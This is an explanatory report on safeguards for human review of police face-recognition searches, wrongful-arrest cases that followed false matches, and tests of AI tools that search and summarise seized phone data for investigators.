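Most of the proposed safeguards come from a method for forensic laboratories called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner studies the item from the crime scene first, then sees other information in a fixed order and only when she needs it. Stewart and Kukucka recommend an expanded version for face searches, in which reviewers never see irrelevant information. They see relevant but potentially biasing information as late as possible, and the time they see it is recorded. The experiments described above show that the biases exist, but there is much less evidence that these procedures reduce errors in face searches, and Stewart and Kukucka did not test them.

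Before opening the candidate list, the reviewer examines the probe image and writes down what she can see (the shape of an ear, a scar, the hairline) and what the picture is too poor to show. This makes her less likely to see a scar in a blur just because a candidate has one. It takes a few minutes but can save time, because she may decide that the picture isn't worth searching.

**Hiding biographical information.** Removing candidates' criminal records from the screen is the easiest safeguard to justify, because a criminal record cannot help anyone compare two faces. It is less effective if the database holds only custody photographs, since the reviewer then knows that every candidate has been arrested before.

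**Shuffling the list** means that the first face is no longer always the algorithm's top match. Reviewers should know that the list is shuffled, or they will go on treating the first face as the top match. Stewart and Kukucka also suggest showing the faces one at a time and reminding the reviewer that the right person may not be there. Both ideas come from research on eyewitness line-ups. Shuffling suits short lists, because in a list of 200 faces it could put the right one at number 170.

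For some searches, the EU's AI Act requires two people to verify the result separately. British practice falls short of that. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the National Physical Laboratory's test, an operator who confirms a match passes the picture to the investigating officer, who reviews it for accuracy. That officer knows what the operator decided, probably knows the case well and may badly want a suspect. To make the second check independent, the software could send another operator the whole list of candidates, in a different order and without the first operator's answer.

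When a reviewer picks the wrong person from a candidate list, the mistake may never come to light, because nobody on the list is known to be innocent. An eyewitness line-up includes people whom police know to be innocent, so a witness who picks one of them is clearly wrong. Stewart and Kukucka suggest doing the same with candidate lists by adding similar-looking people who had died before the crime. White and colleagues suggest adding known matches to see how many the reviewers find. A unit that did both would learn its own error rates during ordinary work, as long as the software removed the added faces before anyone acted on them.

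**Selecting able reviewers.** The Australian passport officers' individual scores ranged from 20% to 85% and were unrelated to length of service. White and colleagues therefore propose choosing staff by testing them on realistic lists. Of all these measures, testing probably gains the most for the effort, since a test takes less than an hour and the benefits of training are small and inconsistent. But the specialists who did so well numbered only seven and still got three lists in ten wrong, and nobody knows whether talent, training or feedback from colleagues made them better.

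London's Metropolitan Police has a unit of "super-recognisers", officers with an exceptional memory for faces. Its founder, Mike Neville, thinks the force should spend more on people like them and less on software. The New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) reports figures he obtained showing that the force identified 10,431 suspects from images in the year to March 2025, only 2,126 of them through software. The figures support him less than they seem to, because they don't include how many identifications were wrong, or how many came from officers who recognised someone they had already met, which is far easier than comparing strangers.

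### The case against hiding the score

Hiding the score and the order from reviewers withholds what is sometimes the best information available. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the algorithm put the right photograph first more than 99.9% of the time when the person was in the database. No group of people in any of these experiments came close to that accuracy. A reviewer given a shuffled list without scores could easily reject a true match that the algorithm had placed well ahead of the rest.

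Mueller and colleagues provide direct evidence for this objection. Half of their participants saw the algorithm's similarity score, and half saw only its verdict, "match" or "mismatch". Accuracy improved about equally in both groups. But those who saw only the verdict became more inclined to answer "match", and their confidence changed as much on pairs that were difficult for the algorithm as on easy ones. Those who saw the score changed their minds less when it was close to the threshold, as they should. If reviewers are shown the algorithm's result at all, they should therefore see the score.

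The order of the candidates is excellent evidence if the person is in the database but misleading if he is not, and the reviewer doesn't know which is the case. Delaying the scores is a good compromise. The software selects the ten highest-scoring candidates, shuffles them and hides their scores. The reviewer records her judgment, then sees the scores and may revise it, and the audit trail keeps both answers. Mueller's participants followed a similar sequence, judging every pair alone before they saw the algorithm's advice, so their results support delaying the scores at least as much as they support showing them.

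The revised answer is not independent, and Agudo's participants often abandoned a correct first judgment after seeing a wrong rating. A force could reduce this risk by sending the case to a second reviewer, who sees neither answer, whenever the first reviewer disagrees with a high score.

### The UK police database

Britain has had to make many of these choices in public. The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody images, and police run around 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the Home Office. The National Physical Laboratory found that the search program produced false matches much more often for some groups of people than for others. The table shows how often a search for someone who was not in the test database returned at least one false match.

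| Person searched for | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| White woman | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| Asian man | 0.4% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Asian woman | 0.0% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Black man | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| Black woman | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% |

Age also affected the rate, which at 0.80 was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41. A wrong match puts the person in the returned photograph at risk, and that person usually belongs to the same group as the person in the probe. The National Physical Laboratory calculated results at 0.70 for searches with the same demographic mix as recent arrests. Black women would be about 1% of the people searched for but 9% of the top-ranked wrong matches.

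The size of the gap in real searches is less certain. The test database held equal numbers of Black, Asian and white men and women, but most people whom British police arrest are white men, so a database that reflects arrests contains many more lookalikes for a white man. White and colleagues suspected this effect when their participants did slightly worse on white faces, which were the majority in the Australian database. The real difference between groups may be smaller than in the table, although a database of 19 million images will produce more false matches for everyone. The test also left out human review, so it can't show how many of the false matches an operator would have rejected.

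Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained of fewer investigative leads, and the council reversed the change within weeks. An inspection report dates both the increase and the reversal to November 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

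The fall from 56% to 14% includes both true matches that police lost and false ones that they avoided, so it overstates the loss to detectives. The laboratory's results suggest that a higher threshold would keep most true matches when the pictures are sharp, but might lose many when they are blurred. The council could have tested this by running a few hundred solved cases at both settings. Instead, police gave up a measured reduction in bias without anyone checking how large the benefit would be, and relied on human review to catch the additional errors.

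The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. According to the Home Office's summary, the operational setting finds a person who is in the database in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's test, a threshold of 0.85 did so in only 97.4%, so the setting is probably about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are substantial.

Ministers heard about the bias in October 2024, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, but the laboratory's report did not appear until December 2025. The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of the problem only the week before it issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), in which it said it was disappointed not to have been told sooner. By then the Home Office had asked the police inspectorate to examine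 how forces use these searches.

The inspectors reported in November 2026 that they could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests, according to Biometric Update. That is weak reassurance, because forces often lacked the records to show what their searches had achieved. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reported that forces are supposed to audit 1% of their search records, but 22 of the 43 in England and Wales sent in an incomplete return or none, and seven had not appointed an auditor. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* acknowledges that police have taken steps to deal with the bias but calls for more to reduce the risk of wrongful arrests. Its 16 recommendations include clearer national standards and better training for investigators.

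Before the inspectors reported, the government had announced plans for a law on police face recognition and an independent regulator with the power to pause its use. According to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, forces will also have to show independent evidence that their software does not discriminate by age, sex or race. Police are still using the old program, as the campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out in its response to the inspection. The Home Office had expected a replacement from the company Idemia to be in operation in 2026, but now plans to make it available to forces in 2027.

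The Home Office says police can use the new program at settings with no statistically significant difference between groups. This is encouraging, but the old program also meets that standard at a threshold of 0.85. At that threshold, 1.2% of searches for Black women returned a stranger and no searches for white people did, but the test was too small to confirm a difference of that size. Whether the new program treats people more equally will therefore depend on the threshold police choose, and on whether they keep to it when forces complain about losing leads.

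## Checking a lead before acting on it

Suppose two trained reviewers compare the faces separately and pick the same man. The detective now has a name, but only as an investigative lead. It justifies further inquiry but not, by itself, an arrest or a charge. Reviewers make mistakes, and even the specialists in the passport study got three lists in ten wrong. Even if reviewers never made mistakes, a search of a large database would still turn up people who really do look like the offender.

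### How often the candidate is the offender

This example uses invented numbers. A police force searches a database of one million photographs, each of a different person. On average, a search returns one stranger who looks enough like the offender to be listed as a candidate. The offender is in the database half the time, and when he is, the search finds him 90% of the time. So 1,000 searches return 450 offenders and 1,000 strangers, which means that 450 of the 1,450 candidates, or 31%, are the offender.

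The detective should check how many candidates her own search returned. In this example, if lookalikes turn up independently of one another, a sole candidate has a 45% chance of being the offender, while three candidates have an average chance of 24% each.

In a larger database, the share can be much smaller. FACES, a face-search system run by a Florida sheriff, held over 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for a man whose case appears below. At one lookalike per million, a search of that many people would return about 38 strangers. Even if the offender were always in the database and the search always found them, they would be one of about 40 candidates, unless the force set a stricter threshold.

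All this assumes that the probe image shows the offender. In Jacksonville, Florida, someone took a supermarket assistant manager's photographs from the internet and sent them to an undercover officer posing as a child. Deputies used face recognition to identify the man in the photographs and arrested him, according to The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026). The software had apparently identified him correctly, but he had not sent the messages.

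### What counts as corroboration

Corroboration is evidence that supports a lead without depending on the tool's output or on the likeness that produced it. The strength of this evidence can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the candidate is the offender, divided by the chance of seeing it if he is not. Suppose the candidate's phone was beside the corner shop at the time of the robbery. If that would be true of half of guilty candidates and one in 200 innocent ones, the ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.005, or 100.

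To combine this with the face match, the detective multiplies the starting odds of 0.45 to 1 by the ratio. This gives odds of 45 to 1, or a 98% chance that the suspect is the robber. The table compares other kinds of evidence using invented ratios.

| Evidence added to the match | Likelihood ratio | Chance that he is the offender |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31% |
| A witness picks his photograph | 2 | 47% |
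| His phone was beside the shop | 100 | 98% |
| He paid by card in a distant town at the time | 1/100 | 0.4% |

A likelihood ratio depends on the candidate's circumstances as well as on the evidence. If he lives above the shop that was robbed, his phone would be there most evenings whether or not he robbed it, so its location is almost no evidence against him.

When a face search has produced the suspect, a witness who picks him from a photo line-up adds little evidence. Police surround the suspect with "fillers", innocent people who look like him. But the search selected him because he looks like the offender, while the fillers only look like him. As the ACLU points out, an innocent suspect will therefore usually be the closest match to the face the witness remembers. If a witness would pick a guilty suspect 80% of the time and an innocent lookalike 40% of the time, a pick only doubles the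 odds that the suspect is guilty.

A line-up after a face search is better at clearing a candidate than at confirming him. The ACLU slightly overstates the problem when it argues that a witness who picks the candidate merely repeats the match, because the witness can also reject his photograph. With the same numbers, the chance that he is the culprit falls from 31% to 13% if the witness doesn't pick him.

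Several opinions based on the same likeness are weaker evidence than they can appear. If a witness, a second officer and a comparison with holiday photographs each had a ratio of 2 and were independent, together they would raise the chance to 78%. The real figure is lower because all three rest on the same likeness.

### Five checks before an arrest

The most useful checks look for facts that would probably be different if the candidate were an innocent lookalike.

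1. Find out where he was, from work shifts, card payments or phone location. If he lives far away, look for evidence of the journey.
2. Follow the records that the crime left, such as a payment, an online order or a car. These start from the offender instead of the candidate, so they can lead to someone the face search never returned.
3. Compare height, build, scars and tattoos with the footage. A clear difference can rule him out, but a scar counts only if he had it on the day of the crime.
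4. Look for evidence against the match. Decide before each check what result would count against it, and record that result if it comes.
5. Tell the judge who issues the warrant where the name came from and what every check found.

For the corner-shop robbery, an honest application might read: "A face search returned 20 candidates, and this man was third. The still is blurred, and the similarity score is not the probability that he is the robber. The shopkeeper picked his photograph, but only after the search had selected him for his resemblance to the person in the still. His phone was near the shop at the time. Cameras on the road outside did not record his car." This gives a judge much more to weigh than "police identified the suspect".

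In the United States, the judge has to decide whether there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime. Courts don't define it as a percentage, so the calculation doesn't show whether 31% would be enough. Police also never know the real percentage for a particular search.

Most of these checks take hours, or days if a bank or phone company has to answer a legal demand. The delay can matter when a suspect is dangerous or likely to destroy evidence. But in each of the three cases below, weeks or months passed between the crime and the arrest.

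### Angela Lipps: two forces, one match

In 2025, a woman used a fake military identity card to take money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who had a similar case, searched for the face on a fake card using Clearview AI, a commercial tool that holds billions of pictures from the internet. In *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*, Sottile (2026) reported that the search returned Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother who lived over 1,000 miles away in Tennessee. West Fargo shared the result with Fargo. A judge signed a warrant on 1 July, and officers arrested her on 14 July. She was held until Christmas Eve and released after her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes.

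Fargo's police chief at the time, Dave Zibolski, at first defended the investigation, telling a local broadcaster that the match was not the only reason for the case, according to WDAY Radio's *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation*. Days later he admitted errors. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reported that his detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with the surveillance photographs. Zibolski pointed out that someone who uses a fake card is not necessarily the person pictured on it. So even a perfect match to the card might not have identified the thief.

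Zibolski would not specify the other investigative steps, because the case was still open. The only one reporters have described, in Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026), is a comparison of the surveillance video with Lipps's social media and driving licence photograph. That comparison also relied on likeness, so it could have ruled her out but could not provide independent support for the lead.

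Lipps is suing the city and the detective for $10 million. Her complaint alleges that she did not look like the woman on the video and that no witness, record or transaction connected her to the thefts, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. The defendants deny that the detective relied on the match alone or misrepresented it, but they acknowledge that Fargo had no written policy on face recognition and no in-house training, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. They have asked the judge to dismiss the suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

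The match may not explain all of her time in jail. Fargo police told Sottile that they could not determine whether she spent over three months in a Tennessee jail because of a probation violation or because she fought extradition. Her lawyers had seen an email, sent to North Dakota officials on the day of the arrest, notifying them of it. Zibolski said his department did not learn until December that she was in the local jail. Police can't count on anyone quickly noticing that they have arrested the wrong person.

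West Fargo police had the same match and charged nobody. Their chief explained that detectives "did not have enough evidence", according to WDAY Radio's *West Fargo Police Chief clarifies involvement in Lipps case*. This is the best available comparison of how two forces can treat the same lead, but it doesn't show that West Fargo police checked Lipps's whereabouts or doubted the match. They also passed her name to colleagues who later sought her arrest.

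Clearing a suspect can be harder than accusing one. Prosecutors dismissed the charges against a Tennessee woman after an AI-aided arrest, but they can file them again. In September 2026, her lawyer told a reporter that they had asked for a specific admission that she was not involved and had not received one (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*).

### Robert Dillon: checks that nobody passed on

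In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave with him. In August 2024, police arrested Robert Dillon, who lives more than 300 miles away, but prosecutors later dropped the charge. The account below comes from the ACLU's complaint, and no court has yet decided whether it is true.

An officer photographed the restaurant's computer screen while it played the surveillance footage. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office apparently used those photos, or others of equally poor quality, for a face search and reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features." The investigating officer included that phrase in his warrant application. A judge could easily mistake it for a 93% chance that Dillon was guilty.

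According to the ACLU, the officer had several reasons to doubt the match:

- The restaurant's manager had called the suspect a "regular customer".
- Dillon said on the phone that he had never been to the town and had a scar from his hairline to his nose.
- Licence-plate readers had not recorded either of his vehicles in the county on the day of the crime, the day before or the day after.

The plate search is the weakest evidence of these. He could have travelled in someone else's car, and even if he drove his own, it might not have passed a plate reader. If a guilty man's car had an even chance of passing one, finding no record of it roughly halves the odds that he is guilty, which lowers the probability from 31% to 18%. The manager's remark is much stronger evidence, because hardly anyone is a regular at a restaurant 300 miles from home. The scar would also be strong evidence if the footage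 was clear enough to show one, but the ACLU describes the face as low-resolution and partly in shadow.

The ACLU alleges that the officer left all three out of the application. The application did include the manager's choice of Dillon's photograph and the fact that the face search had identified him, as if each result supported the other. The manager had written that she was "100%" sure. An officer could reasonably give weight to a witness who knew the suspect by sight, since people recognise familiar faces far better than unfamiliar ones. But if Dillon's account is right, she had never seen him before, and she chose him two months after the crime from a set of photographs built around a lookalike.

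Police also appear never to have asked McDonald's for its records. The suspect collected food without ordering at the counter, so the ACLU infers that he ordered online, and the order might have led to a name or a payment card. Older footage of a regular customer might have provided a better picture. Both checks would have sought evidence about the offender without requiring anyone to decide whether Dillon looked like him.

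ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026) reports that the police agencies in Jacksonville and Jacksonville Beach declined to comment on the case. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs FACES, said that search results are "never 'matches'" and that it was wrong to arrest someone solely because he appeared in them. The original suit included Pinellas, but the amended complaint does not list its sheriff as a defendant.

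### Alain Vizcay Osorio: a judge's ruling

In August 2024, a man calling himself Ernesto Ramirez tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The fullest account is *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, from the legal news site Diario Judicial. A detective, Ryan Kilmer, ran a clear image of the man through a face search, which returned a custody photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a Facebook profile under another name. Kilmer concluded that the profile was Osorio's, but his reasons are not on record. In a sworn complaint, he said he had found the photograph using "investigative tools" and that the men matched.

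Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025 and took him to Kentucky, where he stayed in jail until he got bail on 24 January. A grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case for good in May because Osorio had shown that he was at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque. Osorio sued. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and asked the court to decide the lawsuit in his favour without hearing evidence.

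In November 2026, the federal judge S. Chad Meredith let the wrongful-arrest suit against Kilmer proceed. He ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). For now, he also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law. Kilmer argued that no earlier case had forbidden officers to rely on face recognition alone. Meredith replied that any reasonable officer would know not to, and compared unquestioning faith in the software to faith in a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers.

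The judge ruled on the legal principle but had to assume at this stage that Osorio's allegations were true. The evidence may show that Kilmer did more than the allegations suggest. The decision also comes from a trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it.

The ruling is narrower than the headlines imply, because Osorio alleges both that Kilmer did nothing to corroborate the match and that he hid where it came from. The case is different if an officer discloses the search and also has a witness's identification from a line-up. The ruling doesn't decide whether that identification counts as corroboration, the most important question in cases like Dillon's.

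### How many cases there are

In its July 2026 complaint, the ACLU counted 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States after incorrect face-search results. In more than half, a witness picked the wrong person from a photo line-up. The complaint doesn't name Osorio, and The Florida Trib reported the assistant manager's arrest two months later, so the current count is about 17. The count also depends on which cases qualify. The arrest in Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* would add another, though a casino ran that search. The assistant manager's arrest would not count if the list covered only mistaken matches.

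The true number is probably higher, because cases take years to surface. Maryland police had an Oklahoma woman, Kimberlee Williams, arrested in June 2021, but the public didn't learn of it until April 2026. Courts also erase the records of people whose charges fail, which helps them but makes the mistakes harder to find. The Jacksonville assistant manager's record was still in a public database only because the clerk had taken more than a year to remove it.

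Some defendants never learn that software picked them out. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* gives the example of a report stating that officers identified someone "upon review of surveillance footage and subsequent investigation". Kilmer's "investigative tools" had the same effect. A defendant who pleads guilty without knowing about the search won't appear on any list of such cases.

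The count also cannot be turned into an error rate, because no source gives national figures for how many face searches led to arrests or how many of those arrests were right.

### Why "lead only" rules fail

Two of the three forces had a rule against what their officers allegedly did. Under Florence's policy, a face match could not establish probable cause without further investigation. Jacksonville Beach's order called results "strictly investigative leads", but according to the ACLU it did not specify what follow-up an officer should do, what a judge should hear or which supervisor should review the case. An officer who has compared the photographs himself can believe that he has obeyed such an order.

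Rules usually forbid an arrest based "solely" on a facial recognition match, but almost any extra step satisfies that requirement. When Jacksonville deputies arrested Jalil Richardson for stealing a vehicle, he had time sheets showing that he was at work in North Carolina. The sheriff's office defended the arrest partly by saying that the victim had picked him from a line-up, according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*. Detroit and Indiana have closed this gap by prohibiting arrests based only on a face match and a photo line-up.

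Warnings also tend to get lost when a search result passes between agencies. The person who runs the search sees the whole list of names and the quality of the picture, but the detective may receive only one name and a percentage. Fargo's detectives didn't know which picture West Fargo had searched with. The prosecutor and the judge can review only what the detective writes down. Prosecutors reviewed the Lipps case before it went ahead, as Zibolski pointed out in KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026), but their review did not prevent the mistake.

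Fargo's new policy is considerably better than a warning alone. Under the Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), detectives should submit all probe images from an incident. They must record how many leads the search produced and how they checked the person's identity. A supervisor must confirm that independent evidence supports the match before the case goes to a prosecutor. If anyone had applied these rules to Lipps's case, the supervisor would have had to ask what connected her to Fargo.

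But the policy's examples of further checks include a "review of open social media accounts", and it doesn't distinguish between finding a post that places the person in Fargo on the day of the crime and looking at more pictures of her face. Such a post would corroborate the lead, whereas looking at more pictures is the step that reportedly failed in 2025. The policy also doesn't explicitly require officers to tell the judge about the search.

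A better rule would specify which evidence counts and which doesn't. It would require at least one fact that connects the candidate to the crime without relying on anyone's view of his face, and it would make the officer list the results that went against the match. The drawback is that some guilty people would escape arrest for longer, and a robber who left no evidence except an image of his face might never be arrested. But in the illustrative calculation, arresting people on a match and a line-up pick would mean arresting slightly more innocent people than guilty ones.

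### The police case for searching

In that calculation, any one person in the database had a one in two million chance of being the offender before the search, and a candidate has a 31% chance after it. No other step in the investigation is likely to narrow the field so much. Once police have a name, they can check shifts, payments and phone records that they could not have looked for earlier. Without the search, many cases would end with the person in a blurred image still unidentified. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office calls the software "just one tool in a large toolbox", which is fair if officers also use other methods to investigate.

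Some uses also carry less risk. Fargo's policy allows searches to identify trafficking victims and the dead. A wrong match in these searches can still distress a family or waste time, but it is less likely to put an innocent person in jail.

There is far too little evidence from solved cases to support this argument. London's count of suspects identified through software does not show which of them officers could have found without it, and British forces often lack the records to work out what their searches achieved. Fargo now requires a monthly review of its searches and case outcomes. Published figures from many such reviews would be more useful than success stories or lawsuits.

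A Cleveland murder case shows how easily police can jeopardize the evidence a lead produces. A Clearview search returned eight photographs, two of them of the man police came to suspect, according to Boing Boing's *Cleveland cops ruin murder case by using AI to get search warrant* (2025). Officers obtained a warrant for his home and found what they say is the murder weapon. A judge excluded the evidence because the warrant application was misleading, and prosecutors admitted that they probably could not win without it. Techdirt's *Ohio Judge* reported that both police employees involved in the search testified that they had never been trained in face recognition.

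According to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*, the detective concealed the search and told the judge there had been an "identification". The group argued that the court should exclude the evidence because the rest of the application could not establish probable cause. An appeals court reversed the exclusion in September 2025 and sent the case back. The case was on appeal again by April 2026, according to a brief published by NACDL (2026), an association of criminal defence lawyers. If the application had described the search accurately, the judge might have refused the warrant until the detective found more evidence, but prosecutors would not have spent more than a year defending what he left out.

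## Searching and summarising seized phones and case files

When a face search picks out a man, the evidence that would implicate or clear him is often on a phone, such as a message arranging to meet, a photograph with a time and place attached, or a taxi receipt from the other side of town. Suppose the phone seized after the corner-shop robbery holds 100,000 messages. The detective has to find the few that matter, including any that could help clear her suspect.

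### From the phone to the case file

Ng and colleagues divide a digital investigation into six steps: collection, identification, extraction, analysis, documentation and presentation. An officer usually seizes the device. A specialist then decides which kinds of data are relevant, often after asking the officer for more information, and copies them from the device. To work out what happened, the specialist forms hypotheses and tests them against the data. The last two steps produce a report that a non-expert can follow and, sometimes, an explanation in court.

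When a laboratory extracts data from a seized phone, the detective typically gets back a USB stick and a report. One officer in *A Ronin Without a Master* called this a "data dump to people who don't understand what it means". The study cites an estimate that a single phone can yield up to 33 million pages. The same officer said that even when a laboratory extracts 50 gigabytes, people don't have time to review it all.

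The copy may also be incomplete, because encryption, the make of the phone and its software version all limit what a specialist can extract. Some messages are stored on a company's servers, and the phone holds only temporary keys to the account. Those keys can expire within days or weeks, but specialists may not examine the phone for months. No search tool can find a message that the extraction missed, so the detective needs to know which apps and dates the copy covers before she draws any conclusion from an empty result.

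### What software does with the copy

AI now helps with six kinds of work on this material. The errors below are invented but typical.

| Task | Example of an error | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | A new abuse image lands among holiday photographs | Look at a sample of the discarded images |
| Transcribing calls and voice notes | "I didn't take it" becomes "I did take it" | Play the recording around any phrase that matters |
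| Translating | A slang insult becomes a threat | Have a speaker of the language read the original |
| Ranking messages | "Usual place, 9" ranks near the bottom | Read a random sample of low-ranked messages |
| Answering questions | The answer merges two people called Dan | Open the conversations behind the answer |
| Summarising | The summary omits the message that explains another | Compare it with the full log for the important hours |

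The British government's June 2026 announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, describes a kidnapping case in which AI reviewed 800 hours of footage in three hours, leading to an early guilty plea. A speech given at the time, *Policing Minister on the launch of PoliceAI*, adds that software translated Romanian data equivalent to 500,000 e-books, which led to the arrest of a gang. The tools found useful evidence in more material than anyone could have reviewed in time. But neither account includes an error rate, and because the kidnapping case ended in a guilty plea, no trial tested the footage.

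A Northumbria University report warned that errors can build up when one tool works on another's output, according to Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing*. For example, if a transcription tool gets 95% of the relevant voice notes right, a translation tool gets 95% of those right, and a search tool finds 80% of the correctly translated notes, the detective sees only about 72% of the relevant notes in usable form, even though each tool performs fairly well on its own.

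### How a language model answers a question

A language model is a program that generates text by predicting which words are likely to come next. To answer a question about a phone, a tool commonly retrieves some passages first and then has the model write an answer from them:

1. The software converts each message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
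2. It converts the detective's question in the same way and selects the closest messages, perhaps 20 of them.
3. It gives the model the question and those 20 messages, with an instruction to use nothing else and to cite each message it relies on.
4. The model writes the answer.

Suppose the detective asks, "Did he talk about robbing the shop?" The answer can go wrong in three ways. The search may miss a passage, such as "Usual place, 9", because it doesn't resemble the question. The model may invent content, for example by writing that "D" is Daniel when no message gives a full name. Or the search may return a message without its context. "Did the shop last night" looks like a confession unless the detective also sees the message just before it, in which his mother asks, "Have you got milk in?", which suggests he meant grocery shopping.

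In *DF-graph*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) tried to fix the loss of context. Their program links each message to its replies and neighbours. It finds the messages closest to the question, adds the linked ones and puts them all in date order before the model answers. The researchers compared this with three simpler methods on 35 questions about matters such as motive and concealment. The messages came from five real cases, two public collections and *Crime and Punishment* rewritten as chats.

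In a separate test, eight government forensic examiners drew conclusions from the programs' answers alone.

| Method | Program's answers correct | Examiners' conclusions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Model sees only 35 messages | 21% | 41% |
| Software classifies the question, then filters messages | 33% | 44% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 41% | 56% |
| Retrieval with linked messages | 57% | 78% |

Restoring the context clearly helped, but 57% is still a poor score. Lee and colleagues describe the answers as yes or no, so guessing would get about half of them right if the two were equally common. The lower scores are odd for the same reason, unless the model often failed to give a definite answer. All four methods used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A current model would probably interpret the messages much better, but it couldn't use a message that the search didn't retrieve.

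### Links to the source

Many tools link each statement to its source, as VisPile does. In Cellebrite's *AI For Investigations* (2026), the company's product manager writes that "every result is traceable back to its source". If this is true, the feature is valuable, but it only protects people when someone opens the links.

In Lee's test, the examiners spent an average of 41 seconds on each task with the linked-message program, though the conversations were about 500 messages long, too many to read in that time. In about 91% of their ratings, they agreed that the program's answers were grounded in the messages. The instructions told them to work from the answer alone, so this isn't evidence of carelessness, but it does show how readily an answer with message numbers in it can seem well supported.

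Opening a few links helps, but it leaves most errors in place. Suppose a summary contains 40 statements, five of them unsupported. A detective who checks ten at random has a 78% chance of finding at least one unsupported statement, but on average she finds only 1.25 of the five. Her check is a decent test of whether the summary as a whole is trustworthy, but she still has to check any statement she intends to put to a suspect or a judge.

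Even a link to the right message can mislead her. "Did the shop last night" is a real message, but reading it alone would strengthen the mistake. The link should therefore open the conversation at that message and show the ones before and after it.

*Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (Khatiwala, Addai and Xu, 2026) describes software that gives every database row an identifier, such as "788492af_messages_42", which anyone can use to find the original record. The first part is a code calculated from the device, file location and database name, and the rest gives the table and row.

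The identifier doesn't guarantee that the model copied the record correctly, because the researchers also told the model to clean up what it found. In the paper's illustration, an email address in the raw Snapchat data begins "heisenbergercarro", but the extracted version begins "heisenbergcarro" and has the top confidence score of 10. The difference may be only a typing error in the paper, but in a real case, a detective who requested the account records for the shorter address could end up investigating a stranger.

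### How well the tools perform

In the most detailed recent test, *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026), Das, Ahmed and colleagues gave three language models 2,192 checked records from a public practice phone and asked each for a forensic report. The models had to use only those records, cite them, and state when the evidence was insufficient. The researchers then split each report into single factual claims and compared each one with the records.

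| Model | Claims | Supported | Unsupported or contradicted | Valid citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 202 | 87% | 13% | 145 of 189 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 203 | 77% | 23% | 168 of 189 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 142 | 60% | 39% | 0 of 135 |

All three reports contained all 27 facts that the researchers had decided a report should include. A detective who checked only for those facts would have given each report full marks, even though Llama's report had no valid citations.

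A claim is "unsupported" if the records don't establish it, even if it is a plausible interpretation that may be true. In an investigation, such an interpretation can do as much harm as a fabrication if it looks like a finding.

Das and colleagues also ran a stress test, using 65 records from another phone that they had judged to contain nothing to report. The models still made 48 factual claims, and the records supported only eight of them. The test was artificial, but the problem matters for anyone whose phone police search without good reason. A tool should be able to report that a phone contains nothing relevant.

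None of these models was among the strongest available, and each wrote only one report per phone, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a current commercial product would perform. Checking the reports' claims is likely to remain difficult even as models improve. The researchers were trained in digital forensics, but their first and second assessments disagreed on 118 of 612 claims, nearly one in five.

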